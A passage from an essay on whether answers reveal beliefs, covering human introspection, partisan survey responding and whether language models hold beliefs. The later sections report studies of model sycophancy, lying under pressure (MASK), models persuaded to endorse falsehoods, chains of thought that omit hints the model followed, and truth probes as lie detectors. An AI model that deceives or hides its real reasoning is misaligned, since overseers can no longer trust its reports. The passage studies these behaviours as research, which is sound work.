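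Nisbett and Wilson concluded that neither group had looked inward, and that both had applied a common-sense theory about what moves readers. They therefore proposed that an explanation is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider who knows the situation. They accepted that people often explain themselves correctly, because common-sense theories are often right, as when someone who dislikes a stranger for hitting them can correctly say why.

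The stocking experiment is weaker evidence against any particular shopper's explanation than it seems. The effect of position shows up only when someone compares many shoppers, so nobody could have noticed it by introspection alone. If position made no difference, about 25 people in 100 would choose the right-hand pair. Suppose that 40 did. Perhaps 25 of those 40 would have chosen it anyway, and they would be right to deny that its position had swayed them. A shopper who says that the right-hand pair felt smoother may also be telling the truth about how it felt, even if it felt smoother only because it came last. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection on related grounds, arguing that researchers have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding.

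Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to and sensing, and know their own evaluations and plans better than observers do. So "the right-hand pair is best" may be a good report of a shopper's opinion even if their explanation for it is worthless. This is reassuring for pollsters, who mostly ask people what they believe and less often why.

People's reports of their past opinions are less reliable. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which Bem and McConnell had students write essays against their own views while believing they had freely chosen to. The students' opinions moved towards what they had written. But when the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, the students said they had held their new opinions all along.

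Nonverbal evidence doesn't always settle what someone thinks or feels. Valins and Ray showed slides of snakes to people who feared them, and played sounds that they said were each person's heartbeat. The sounds sped up before electric shocks but not when snakes appeared. Afterwards, these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who knew the sounds were just noise, but they did not say they were less frightened. Nisbett and Wilson interpreted this as a change of mind that the participants could not report. But the participants might have been just as frightened and more willing to approach the snake anyway.

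### Defending a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson compared groups, so they could rarely prove that a particular person's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to do this in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen, then asked the person to explain the choice.

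People noticed the switch at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. The figure was no more than 26% even when the researchers included everyone who claimed in a later interview to have noticed. People were no better at noticing when the two faces were less alike. Johansson and colleagues call this *choice blindness*.

Some of the explanations could not have been true. A person who had chosen a blonde woman might be handed a photograph of a dark-haired one and say they had chosen her for her dark hair. Other people gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a photograph of a solemn face. Raters who did not know which trials involved a switch found the explanations equally confident, detailed and emotional whether or not the photographs had been switched. So a listener could not have told from a person's manner which explanations to trust.

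People may have noticed the switch and been too timid to mention it. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled this out, but those interviews relied on people's accounts of their own behaviour, which the experiment gives us reason to distrust. The false explanations are better evidence that they missed it, because a timid person could have said something vague instead of praising a particular feature of the wrong face.

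The experiment doesn't show that people usually invent their reasons. The photograph in a person's hand is normally excellent evidence of which one they chose, but here the experimenter had swapped the photographs. The participants also had little reason to care which of two strangers they had preferred. The method is still useful because it lets researchers compare true and false explanations from the same person. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, remarked that Nisbett and Wilson's article was famous but no research programme was continuing its work. Research on choice blindness has since become such a programme, and Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, used the method to study what happens in the brain when introspection fails.

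### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that Nisbett and Wilson's evidence came mostly from asking people for information they had never had. On their account, people can report what they are attending to because short-term memory holds it briefly. Saying it aloud doesn't change how they think, as long as they only have to say what they would have attended to anyway. People asked about something they never attended to, such as the effect of a stocking's position, can only infer an answer.

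Researchers should ask people to think aloud during a task, or ask them immediately afterwards what they thought on that occasion, rather than ask them to sum up dozens of trials or say how they would have acted in other circumstances. Even good reports will leave things out, because practised skills need little attention and people tend to stop talking when a task is hard, but these omissions don't make the rest of a report false.

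People's reports during a task can closely match their behaviour, even in an experiment that first seemed to show a conflict between them. Verplanck and Oskamp had people sort illustrated cards into two piles and state the rules they were following. When the researchers rewarded correct sorting, people put 71.8% of the cards in the right pile but stated a correct rule only 48.4% of the time, so they seemed to know more than they could say. But people who guess will still sort half the cards correctly. If they knew the answer for 43.6% of the cards and guessed the other 56.4%, they would get 43.6 + 28.2 = 71.8% right. So they probably knew the answer about as often as they could state the rule. When Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment in 1963, people put the card where they said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

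Specific answers are better evidence than general ones. Suppose a researcher asks whether someone solved a puzzle by breaking it into steps. The person could easily say "yes" without remembering anything. But without remembering the steps, they would find it hard to describe particular ones that suit the puzzle and match the moves they made. Ericsson and Simon point out that no researcher would let people show they had solved a problem by raising a hand instead of giving the solution.

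These findings tell us little about sincerity, because nobody sorting cards had a reason to misstate the rule.

### Answering for one's side

The crowd at Donald Trump's first inauguration in 2017 was smaller than the one at Barack Obama's, but Trump claimed it was larger. The political scientists Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people photographs of the two crowds and asked which had more people in it. About 15% of Republicans chose the obviously smaller crowd, compared with 4% of Democrats. Most of those Republicans probably didn't believe that it had more people in it.

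*Expressive responding* is giving a survey answer to show support for a side instead of saying what one believes. People do something similar outside politics. A diner who had good service and terrible food may call the service terrible if nobody asks about the food.

In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) offered some people money for correct answers to factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans tend to differ. In the first experiment, the payments reduced the gap between the two parties' answers by more than half. In the second, they also offered a smaller payment for "don't know", and the gap shrank by about 80%.

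Without a payment for "don't know", people who have no idea of the answer lose nothing by guessing in their party's favour. Suppose a question has four possible answers and a correct one earns a dollar. Any guess is then worth 25 cents on average. If "don't know" earns 33 cents, guessing in their party's favour costs them an average of 8 cents. The large drop suggests that many people who give partisan answers are aware that they don't know the answer.

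### Making honesty pay

Paying for correct answers reveals which answer a person thinks most likely, but not their degree of belief in it. A researcher who wants a number can use a *scoring rule*, which bases the payment on both the person's stated probability and what turns out to be true. The quadratic rule pays:

payment = 1 − (outcome − report)²

Suppose someone's degree of belief in a statement is 0.7. The table shows what they would earn, in dollars, from different reports under the quadratic rule and under a simpler rule that pays 1 minus the distance between the report and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

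| Report | Payment if true | Payment if false | Expected payment | Expected payment under the simpler rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Under the quadratic rule, this person expects the most from reporting 0.7. The simpler rule would encourage them to claim certainty. In general, someone with degree of belief p who reports r expects:

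p × [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when r equals p. So someone who cares only about their average earnings does best by reporting honestly, whatever they believe, and the researcher doesn't need to know the belief in advance. Someone who dislikes risk will report a number closer to 0.5, where the payment varies less.

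It also assumes that they don't enjoy giving a partisan answer. In the example, cheering for one's party by reporting 0.9 instead of 0.7 costs only four cents. Suppose the pleasure of cheering is worth k dollars times the reported number, and the researcher multiplies the quadratic payment by S. Someone who believes a statement to degree p then does best to report p + k/(2S). If k is 0.40 and S is 1, someone who believes it to degree 0.7 will report 0.9. If S is 10, they will report 0.72. Larger payments should therefore bring answers closer to what people believe, if cheering is what distorts the answers.

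### Why do the gaps shrink?

Payment could also reduce a gap without making anyone more honest. A Republican who is asked about the economy under a Democratic president may think the president is doing badly and infer that the economy must be too. Researchers call this kind of biased reasoning *congenial inference*. If he is offered money for a correct answer, he may think for longer and remember how quickly his sister found a new job. He would be sincere either way. In a 2019 review, *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, Bullock and Gabriel Lenz concluded that partisan answers often do not come from sincere, considered differences of belief, but that their actual source is difficult to determine.

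Other studies found less insincerity. Berinsky (2017), in *Telling the truth about believing the lies*, tried several ways to discourage expressive answers about political rumours, such as the rumour that Obama is a Muslim, and found only limited evidence that people were giving such answers. PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020) describes a study in which people chose news to consult before answering. The researchers also tracked the web browsing of 855 consenting participants. The partisan slant of the news these participants read in everyday life matched their choices in the study, which is independent evidence that they were not choosing news just for show.

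*Expressive Survey Responding* (Malka and Adelman, 2022) offers another way to interpret the payments. It argues that many partisans use factual claims as interchangeable justifications for loyalties that hardly change. Money may persuade someone to drop the claim that unemployment has risen, but they will find another reason to oppose the president and will vote as before. This may well be true of voting, but it doesn't make the original claim a belief. The political scientist Matthew Graham objects that acting as a believer would does not make someone a believer. A dispositionalist would want to know more, such as whether evidence against the claim would surprise them.

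People can answer sincerely without being confident. Graham and Yair (2023) found little expressive responding among people who said that fraud had decided the 2020 presidential election, but only about half of them confidently believed it, while the rest suspected that it was probably true. A yes-or-no question groups these people together, whereas a scoring rule could separate them.

The broadest evidence comes from Graham's later *Partisan Expressive Responding* (2026), which reanalysed 44 studies covering 242 questions, according to PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*. On average, methods meant to reduce expressive responding shrank the partisan gap by about a quarter, from 19% of the answer scale to 14%. Payments shrank it by about a third, and requests for honesty shrank it by less.

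Neither explanation fully fits Graham's results. We would expect strong partisans to do more cheering and congenial inference than weak ones, but the methods didn't clearly affect them more. Two experiments varied the size of the payments, and neither gave convincing evidence that larger ones worked better. In two of the three experiments that tested both payments and unpaid requests for honesty, the requests worked as well as the payments. The last two results are hard to explain if people are weighing money against the pleasure of cheering, though the payments may have differed too little in size to matter.

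Recent studies of economic opinion also disagree. Eric Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reports that Graham paid people for correct economic forecasts after the 2024 election and found no evidence of expressive responding. But when Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, paid people for accurate inflation forecasts before and after the same election, the gap between the parties shrank by about 70%.

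Rholes and Wabitsch also found that payment reduced disagreement *within* each party. That might be because some members had been exaggerating more than others, but it might also be because people thought harder or looked up the same published forecast. So we can't tell from even a 70% drop how much of the original gap was insincere.

### Which answers hold up?

We have most reason to trust people when they report what they are thinking during a task, or give a current opinion that they have little to gain by misstating. Their explanations of their own behaviour need to be tested by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Even reports of simple habits can be unreliable once those habits become political. After Republican politicians attacked postal voting in 2020, a sizeable share of Florida Republicans who usually voted by post, according to official records,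 told researchers that they usually voted in person.

It also helps to ask the question that people want to answer. Americans often classify political opinions they agree with as facts. In *Less Partisan but No More Competent* (2025), Graham and Yair let people say whether they agreed with each statement before classifying it. Their classifications became less partisan but no more accurate. Some people had apparently been answering "fact" to mean "I agree", but they were still not good at telling facts from opinions when they could express agreement separately.

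A paid answer needs interpretation because the payment depends on what the researcher counts as correct. Suppose a woman is 80% sure that unemployment has risen, but thinks the government is hiding it. She is also 90% sure that the official figures show no rise, and she knows the researcher will use those figures. Under the quadratic rule, she maximizes her expected payment by reporting 0.1 for "unemployment has risen". A researcher who took this as her degree of belief would be wrong by 0.7, even though the rule worked as designed.

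The researcher could ask instead what the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported. That question is clear, but the respondent's answer would reveal what she believes about the official figures rather than about unemployment. Davidson had a similar worry about inferring beliefs from bets. Paying people to predict public events avoids some of this difficulty, since people who distrust official statistics may still agree next year about who holds office. But many beliefs concern the past, or things that no future event will settle for everyone.

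## Can a language model's beliefs be inferred from its answers?

Paying for accurate answers works with people because they want money. It is hard to offer a language model a credible reward, as Yamin, Tang and colleagues point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), and nobody can safely assume what it would want.

A model's answers are also harder to trace to a belief. It learns to write by continuing text that people wrote. Millions of people who believed that Paris is the capital of France wrote so before the model did, and their beliefs could explain its answer even if it had none. A model can also adopt a role, so if a user asks it to write as a medieval monk, it will state that the sun goes round the Earth. A chatbot's usual helpful manner may be another role, trained into it by its developers. Because each conversation normally starts afresh, two users can ask the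 same model the same question and get opposite answers.

Models are easier to study than people in one way. Asking people what they believe can change what they then decide. With a model, a researcher can avoid this problem by asking for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, and can repeat both hundreds of times.

Some researchers avoid the question of what a model really believes. *BASIL* (2025), a study of sycophancy (the tendency of models to agree with their users), defines a model's "beliefs" as the probabilities it gives when asked, and doesn't assume that they match any internal state. This definition is sensible for measuring sycophancy, but it makes the inference from answers to beliefs valid by definition.

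### Do the answers mean anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's words have no literal meaning. If they are right, a model's answers contain no statements from which to infer a belief.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, and naturally takes her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most of us would still call her statement false, because what she said depends on what she meant. They extend the point to all words, since a sound or a mark means nothing on its own. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can mean part of a car in Britain, and a speaker's intentions help to settle which English they are speaking. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue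 that language models can't have such intentions, partly because models learn only from text and so have no information about the things that words refer to.

Even if words need a speaker's intentions to have meaning, those intentions need not be the model's own. If Sita overhears the sentence about the bat and repeats it without knowing which kind of bat is meant, her words mean whatever the first speaker meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this but think such cases are rare among people. For a model, they might be normal. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, show how even new text could inherit its meaning from human writing. But models sometimes use new names for new things, which they see as a difficulty because no earlier use can determine what those names refer to. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* suggests that the intentions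 of a model's designers could give its outputs meaning instead.

So a model's answers might be meaningful even if the model believes nothing, just as a printed timetable is meaningful without having beliefs. The sceptical argument assumes that models lack the relevant states of mind, so it doesn't show that they lack beliefs. Its appeal to models learning only from text is also weaker for the many models that now learn from images too.

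### From answering to believing

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied interpretationism to chatbots. Smolin and Wilder (2026) quote their summary of the view in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires "if and only if its actions are predicted sufficiently well" by supposing that it is rational and has those beliefs and desires. It doesn't matter that the model got its words from other people, just as most of us learned from others that Paris is the capital of France.

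In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the bolder conclusion that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They regard it as a plain observation that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. They argue that anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and whatever knows something also believes it. Answering is also an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. Cappelen and Dever treat these links as strong evidence but take no position on whether the links are part of what belief is, so they aren't committed to interpretationism.

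There are good replies to two common objections to the view that language models have beliefs. The first objection is that a model is "just autocomplete". But a hundred-dollar bill is dyed fibres, and it doesn't follow that it is *just* dyed fibres and has no value. The second is that models make bizarre mistakes, but small children do too, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs.

Cappelen and Dever's starting observation, that ChatGPT answers questions, is less secure. ChatGPT obviously answers questions in the weak sense in which a pocket calculator answers when someone types in a sum, but few people think a calculator knows arithmetic. Knowledge and belief follow only from answering in a stronger sense. Cappelen and Dever argue that people who say ChatGPT understands them are speaking literally, but how people talk about chatbots is primarily evidence of what those people think.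 *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts that such judgements reflect a tendency to treat chatbots as human.

Goldstein and Lederman's definition at least suggests a test, but prediction alone can't be enough, because a clock is perfectly predictable and has no beliefs. The computer scientist Bryan Wilder notes in his essay *do llms have beliefs* that any behaviour will fit some sufficiently strange set of beliefs and desires. He concludes that the researcher has to specify how a rational believer's outputs would be related to each other and then check whether the model's outputs are related in that way, which turns the principle of charity into a test that a model can fail.

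### One number behind sixteen outputs

In a test of this kind, Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three subjects, each case with one unknown fact. The unknown fact in the medical cases was whether a patient from a US health survey had chronic kidney disease. In transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to find out who is secretly a werewolf, it was whether a particular player was a werewolf. In descriptions of social science experiments, it was whether one condition had produced a higher average result than the other.

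For each case they collected sixteen outputs. One was a numerical probability, two were multiple-choice judgements of how likely the fact was, and thirteen were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet. Their hypothesis was that a single hidden number, *z*, lies behind all sixteen. It runs from 0 to 1, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief. The stated probability should scatter around *z*, and the chance of a "yes" to each decision should rise with it:

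log odds of "yes" = α + β × log odds of *z*

The log odds of a probability *p* are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The numbers α and β describe how the model responds to one prompt. They are estimated from data and stay the same for every case. If α is 1.4 and β is 2, for example, the model would choose "yes" about 20% of the time when *z* is 0.2, half the time when *z* is one third, and 80% of the time when *z* is 0.5.

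After estimating these values on one set of cases, Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* in new cases from the three likelihood reports alone and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also did the reverse, inferring *z* from the decisions to predict the reports. They scored the predictions by taking pairs of cases in which the model's outputs differed and counting how often the prediction ordered them correctly. Guessing would be right half the time. For the most capable models, the predictions were right about 80% to 95% of the time and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the outputs. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, whose decisions were only loosely related to *z*.

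Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference to the predictions. It should have improved them if a model had several conflicting tendencies, triggered by different prompts, instead of one degree of belief.

Smolin and Wilder also tested how well one question predicts a model's decision about a patient. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the improvement over guessing that they got by using all the other outputs, so asking for one number was nearly as informative as asking fifteen questions. For weak models, the stated probability was a considerably poorer guide.

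### The same choice in three forms

Twelve of the thirteen decisions came in matched sets of three. The prompts in each set look different, but anyone who simply wants the best average result should treat them alike. This is the set for a threshold of 33.3%, worked out for a patient whose chance of kidney disease is 0.25 and another whose chance is 0.40:

| Form | Instruction | Chance of 0.25 | Chance of 0.40 |
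|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen if the probability is at least 33.3% | Don't screen | Screen |
| Bet | Gain 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not | (0.25 × 2) − (0.75 × 1) = −0.25, so decline | (0.40 × 2) − (0.60 × 1) = 0.20, so accept |
| Cost of errors | Missing the disease costs 2, needless screening costs 1 | Screening costs 0.75 on average and not screening 0.50, so don't screen | Screening costs 0.60 and not screening 0.80, so screen |

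If a bet wins *r* points for every point risked, accepting is worthwhile when *rp* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). The same inequality applies to screening if a missed case is *r* times as bad as needless screening. Smolin and Wilder used values of 2, 4, 9 and 19 for *r*, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

They estimated the value of *z* at which models switched from "no" to "yes", and plotted the results for three models. The strongest of the three, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the instructed thresholds in all three forms. Weaker models switched at different points depending on the form, and often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently.

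A weak model could therefore recommend screening a patient but decline the matching bet on the same patient. Smolin and Wilder's main test doesn't penalise this, because α and β can differ from prompt to prompt. They suggest that such models have degrees of belief but don't convert them reliably into probabilities. This may be too forgiving, since a model can contradict itself and still count as having a belief.

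But they also ran a stricter test. They estimated the model's habits from two of the three forms and predicted its decisions in the third, taking the threshold from the instruction. In another version, they used two subjects to predict decisions in a third. Predictions remained very accurate for the most capable models but got clearly worse for weaker ones, so the success with strong models doesn't depend on the leniency of the main test.

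### Models that bet against themselves

Other studies have found much less agreement between what models state and what they choose. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave models part of a patient's record and measured the probability the models assigned to diabetes, then revealed the rest and measured it again. They also obtained each model's own estimates of how likely the new information was with and without diabetes, to calculate what the second probability should have been.

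Suppose a model first gives a patient a 0.2 probability of having diabetes, then treats the new information as three times as likely if the patient has diabetes as if the patient doesn't. Its odds should rise from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a probability of 0.43. If it gives 0.8, its answer is 0.37 too high, and the square of that error is 0.14. The average squared error was 0.06 for the most consistent of the seven models and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. For every model except GPT-4o, the probability it gave after seeing the full record predicted the real diagnosis less well than the one it gave after seeing part of it.

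Pal and colleagues also took questions about future events from a forecasting site, measured the probability each model gave to an event, showed it the market's probability, and asked it to bet. A model should bet on an event if its own probability is higher than the market's. No model bet in line with its own probability more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time.

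The researchers told the models that the market was fair, so the models might have replaced their own estimates with the market's. They would then have had no reason to prefer either side and should have bet almost at random. But each model usually bet the same way when the researchers changed the rule for valuing its winnings, so something fairly stable other than the probability Pal and colleagues had measured guided the bets. Either the models acted against their beliefs or the measurements failed to capture those beliefs. The diabetes test and some of the betting tests relied on how strongly a model favoured "T" over "F" as the next character, without letting it reason first. Smolin and Wilder asked for reasoning before every answer and tested several newer models, and either difference could explain their much better results.

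Yamin and colleagues asked whether a model's decisions contain relevant information that its stated probabilities leave out. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and separately diagnoses 40 of them with it. If 30% of both the diagnosed and the undiagnosed patients have the disease, the diagnoses add nothing to the stated probability. If instead 20 of the 40 diagnosed patients have it, and only 10 of the other 60, the diagnoses contain information that the stated probability left out.

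In all sixteen combinations of four models and four medical tasks, the model's decisions gave some information about patients' real conditions that its stated probabilities did not. Using the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting those conditions by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, but by only 5% or 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1.

Random variation in the models' outputs explains this result. A model's stated probability and its decision both vary somewhat from one run to the next. Two imprecise readings of the same degree of belief are better than one, so the decision would add information even if the model knew no more than it stated. Smolin and Wilder's method allows for this variation by inferring *z* from many outputs. When they took *z* into account, the most capable models' decisions contained very little further information about the truth.

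Departures from the rules of probability are also hard to interpret. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for models to incorporate new evidence. Those that departed from Bayes' rule often gave better results on the task than those that came close to it. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilities describe the world badly in the first place, so updating them correctly doesn't help.

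The inconsistencies can also be small. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures how much a trader could win for certain by betting against a model's contradictory forecasts of share prices. For one model, the guaranteed profit averaged about a fifth of a cent per dollar staked. People are inconsistent too, so if having beliefs required consistency, many people would not count as having them. Sommer and Lombrozo's *Do Whales Have Hair?* reports experiments with 500 and 274 participants in which individuals held inconsistent beliefs at the same time.

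### Talking a model out of the round Earth

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, pressured models to change their answers, which none of Smolin and Wilder's prompts did. They chose five claims that people rarely give up, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4, and had a user argue against each for twenty turns. The user appealed to friendship, or argued that a model can't really know anything because it only repeats its training data, but offered no evidence about the claim itself.

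All eight models from October 2025 eventually endorsed the false claim or stopped taking a side. Eight newer models from February 2026 resisted longer, and appeals to friendship worked less well on them, but Sokol and colleagues still found a way to change each one's answer. They conclude that the models didn't treat their original positions as core beliefs, which people normally keep even when they can't answer an argument against them.

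This shows that determined users can change what a model states, but not how often they succeed. Sokol and colleagues held five conversations for each model and claim, and counted a model as giving way at a particular turn if it did so in any of the five. They also didn't try the same script on people.

It is less clear that the models changed their beliefs. One user asked DeepSeek Reasoner to "take a risk with me here, just between us", and it replied that the Earth is flat. Sokol and colleagues discouraged models from pretending and excluded openly hypothetical answers, but a model can play along without saying so. Sperber similarly talked to Filate as though dragons were real, and anyone who wanted to know what Sperber thought would have had to ask him in another setting.

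MASK, a test of lying that Richard Ren and colleagues published in 2025, compares what a model states in reply to neutral questions with what it states when the situation gives it a reason to say something false. For example, a model might say, in reply to a neutral question, that a company has recalled a product, but deny the recall when instructed to act as the company's press officer. The test would count the denial as a lie. If the model wrongly stated in both situations that there had been no recall, it would be mistaken but not lying. The comparison separates honesty from accuracy, which a test that only marked answers right or wrong could not do.

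The comparison depends on treating the neutral answer as the model's belief. Smolin and Wilder point out that this makes sense only if models have beliefs that questions can bring out, and their results support that assumption for capable models. But a neutral question also puts the model in the role of a helpful assistant. A conflict between the two answers shows that the pressure changed what the model stated. To call the second answer a lie, we also have to assume that the press officer's words are the model's own assertions rather than lines it produces for a character.

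### Does written reasoning show how a model reached its answer?

Many models now write out a chain of thought before they answer. If this text described how the model reached its answer, we could learn much more from it than from the answer alone. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues note in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* that this reading requires the model's beliefs to change in step with the text.

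Smolin and Wilder found that written reasoning affects the probabilities models then state. They took thirty cases from each subject and had two models write five pieces of reasoning about each case, without asking for a number. Then they asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. The same model continued from every piece and only the text differed, so the text must have caused that half of the variation.

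But reasoning can influence an answer and still omit other influences. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave reasons for their choice of stockings but never mentioned the stockings' position, which had influenced it. Researchers can check models for similar omissions by adding a hint about the answer to a question, then seeing whether the model follows the hint and whether its reasoning mentions it. When researchers at Anthropic did this in 2025, models often followed the hint without mentioning it.

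A chain of thought is more trustworthy when the model can't solve the problem without it. If a model gets long sums wrong unless it writes down the intermediate results, it probably used those results. If it could have answered correctly without the reasoning, the reasoning may only be a plausible justification.

### Is it the model, the role or the conversation that believes?

Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment also makes it harder to say what has the belief. If a model's reasoning leads to a 20% chance that a player is a werewolf in one run and a 60% chance in another, neither figure is obviously what "the model" believes. Wilder considers attributing beliefs to the underlying model, to the model with particular instructions, or to the model with a whole conversation.

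Smolin and Wilder tested how well some of a model's outputs predicted others, both within a run and between runs. Outputs that followed one piece of reasoning helped predict outputs that followed different reasoning about the same case, so a model's runs have much in common. Predictions were generally better when both sets of outputs followed the same reasoning. This suggests that some degrees of belief belong to the model in general, while others form during a conversation and end with it.

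*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that the probabilities models give in separate conversations often break basic rules, such as that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to one, whereas stronger models are mostly consistent within a single conversation. This consistency does not necessarily mean that the conversation is what holds the beliefs, because the model can read its earlier answers and match them.

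A further problem is that models can play roles. A model playing a flat-Earther may give consistent answers about the edge of the world, and the best interpretation of those answers includes the belief that the Earth is flat. Wilder suggests we might regard the model as a platform that simulates agents with different beliefs. An interpretationist can accept this and choose whichever description predicts best, using the flat-Earther's beliefs to predict the next reply in that conversation and the usual assistant's to predict the reply to the next user. Someone who thinks a belief is a stored state will want to know whether the model keeps any record that the Earth is round while it plays the part, and can't learn this from the flat-Earther's replies.

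### Words that predict words

Smolin and Wilder's argument isn't circular, because they inferred a number from some of a model's outputs and tested it on others. Those other outputs could have failed to fit the number, and with weak models they often did. All sixteen outputs were text, but that isn't in itself an objection, because independent evidence can be verbal.

A stronger objection is that some of the outputs were hardly independent of each other. One prompt asks for the probability that a patient has kidney disease, and another asks whether that probability is at least 33.3%. The model reasons in writing before each answer, so it can work out the same percentage both times and, for the second prompt, compare it with the threshold. Their agreement then shows little more than that the model gives similar answers when asked twice. The bets are a better test, and so is the question of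 whether to screen the patient, which doesn't mention probability.

Even those decisions were hypothetical, since no patient went for screening and no points changed hands. *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* has the same limitation. It compares models' opinions with their "deeds", but those deeds are the models' answers about what they would do in imagined situations.

A sceptic can also explain why the model's outputs fit together. People who think something is likely tend to bet on it, and their writing reflects this, so a system that imitates their writing well enough will reproduce the connection between the estimate and the bet. If the imitation is good enough, we should expect the same text whether the model believes something or only imitates people who do. More text of that kind then can't help us decide between the two hypotheses, just as more Apache sentences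 couldn't have helped Whorf. Interpretationists will reply that the two hypotheses don't really differ, because a system that reproduced the whole pattern would have the belief.

Giving models real tasks would at least separate their choices further from their statements. Suppose a model is asked to repair a program, reports that the fault is in one file, and then spends an hour changing another. Its edits are also text, but they either repair the program or don't, and they would be better evidence of where it expected to find the fault than its report.

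## Can tests of a model's internal states settle what it believes?

When a model is playing a flat-Earther, its replies can't show whether it still keeps a record that the Earth is round, but researchers can look for such a record inside the model. A language model turns each word it reads into a long list of numbers and recalculates the list in dozens of successive layers before it predicts the next word. Anyone with a copy of the model can read these numbers at any point, change some of them and run the model again, which no psychologist can do with a person.

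### Training a probe

The numbers don't come with labels, so researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a property such as truth from them. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) describe the usual steps in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Researchers collect statements known to be true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". They run each statement through the model and copy the numbers for its last word from one of the later layers. They choose the last word because a word's numbers can draw on earlier words but not later ones. The probe receives only these numbers and gives a figure between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe until its figures are close to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. The researchers then test it on new statements.

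Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published a probe of this kind in 2023. They collected 6,084 statements on six topics, trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so a probe that had only learned to recognise facts about animals would have failed on inventions. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reports that they compared five layers, from the middle of the model to the last. The probes did well. When Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt them for a larger model, the new probes classified between 69% and 97% of statements correctly, depending on the topic and layer.

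Levinstein and Herrmann then tested their probes on negated versions of the statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes classified 81% to 83% of the original scientific facts correctly, but only 37% to 41% of the negated ones. Guessing would have got about half right. Training new probes on the original facts and on hundreds of negated statements about companies raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%.

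An invented example shows how a probe can do worse than guessing. Suppose that a model stores just two numbers for each statement. The first is high when the names in it often occur together, and the second is high when the statement is true:

| Statement | True? | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rome is the capital of France | No | 0.2 | 0.1 |
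| Paris is not the capital of France | No | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Rome is not the capital of France | Yes | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A probe trained on the first two rows can use either number and get everything right. If it uses the first, it will get both negated statements wrong.

More varied training statements would solve this problem. But researchers can train a probe only on statements whose truth they already know, and most of those are also widely believed. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would pass tests on such statements. It might still fail on a question such as whether a higher minimum wage raises unemployment, where people disagree and knowing the model's own view would be most useful.

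### A probe without labels

Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, which they describe in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They gave the probe pairs of opposite statements without telling it which was right. If the probe gives *p* to one statement and *q* to its opposite, its penalty is:

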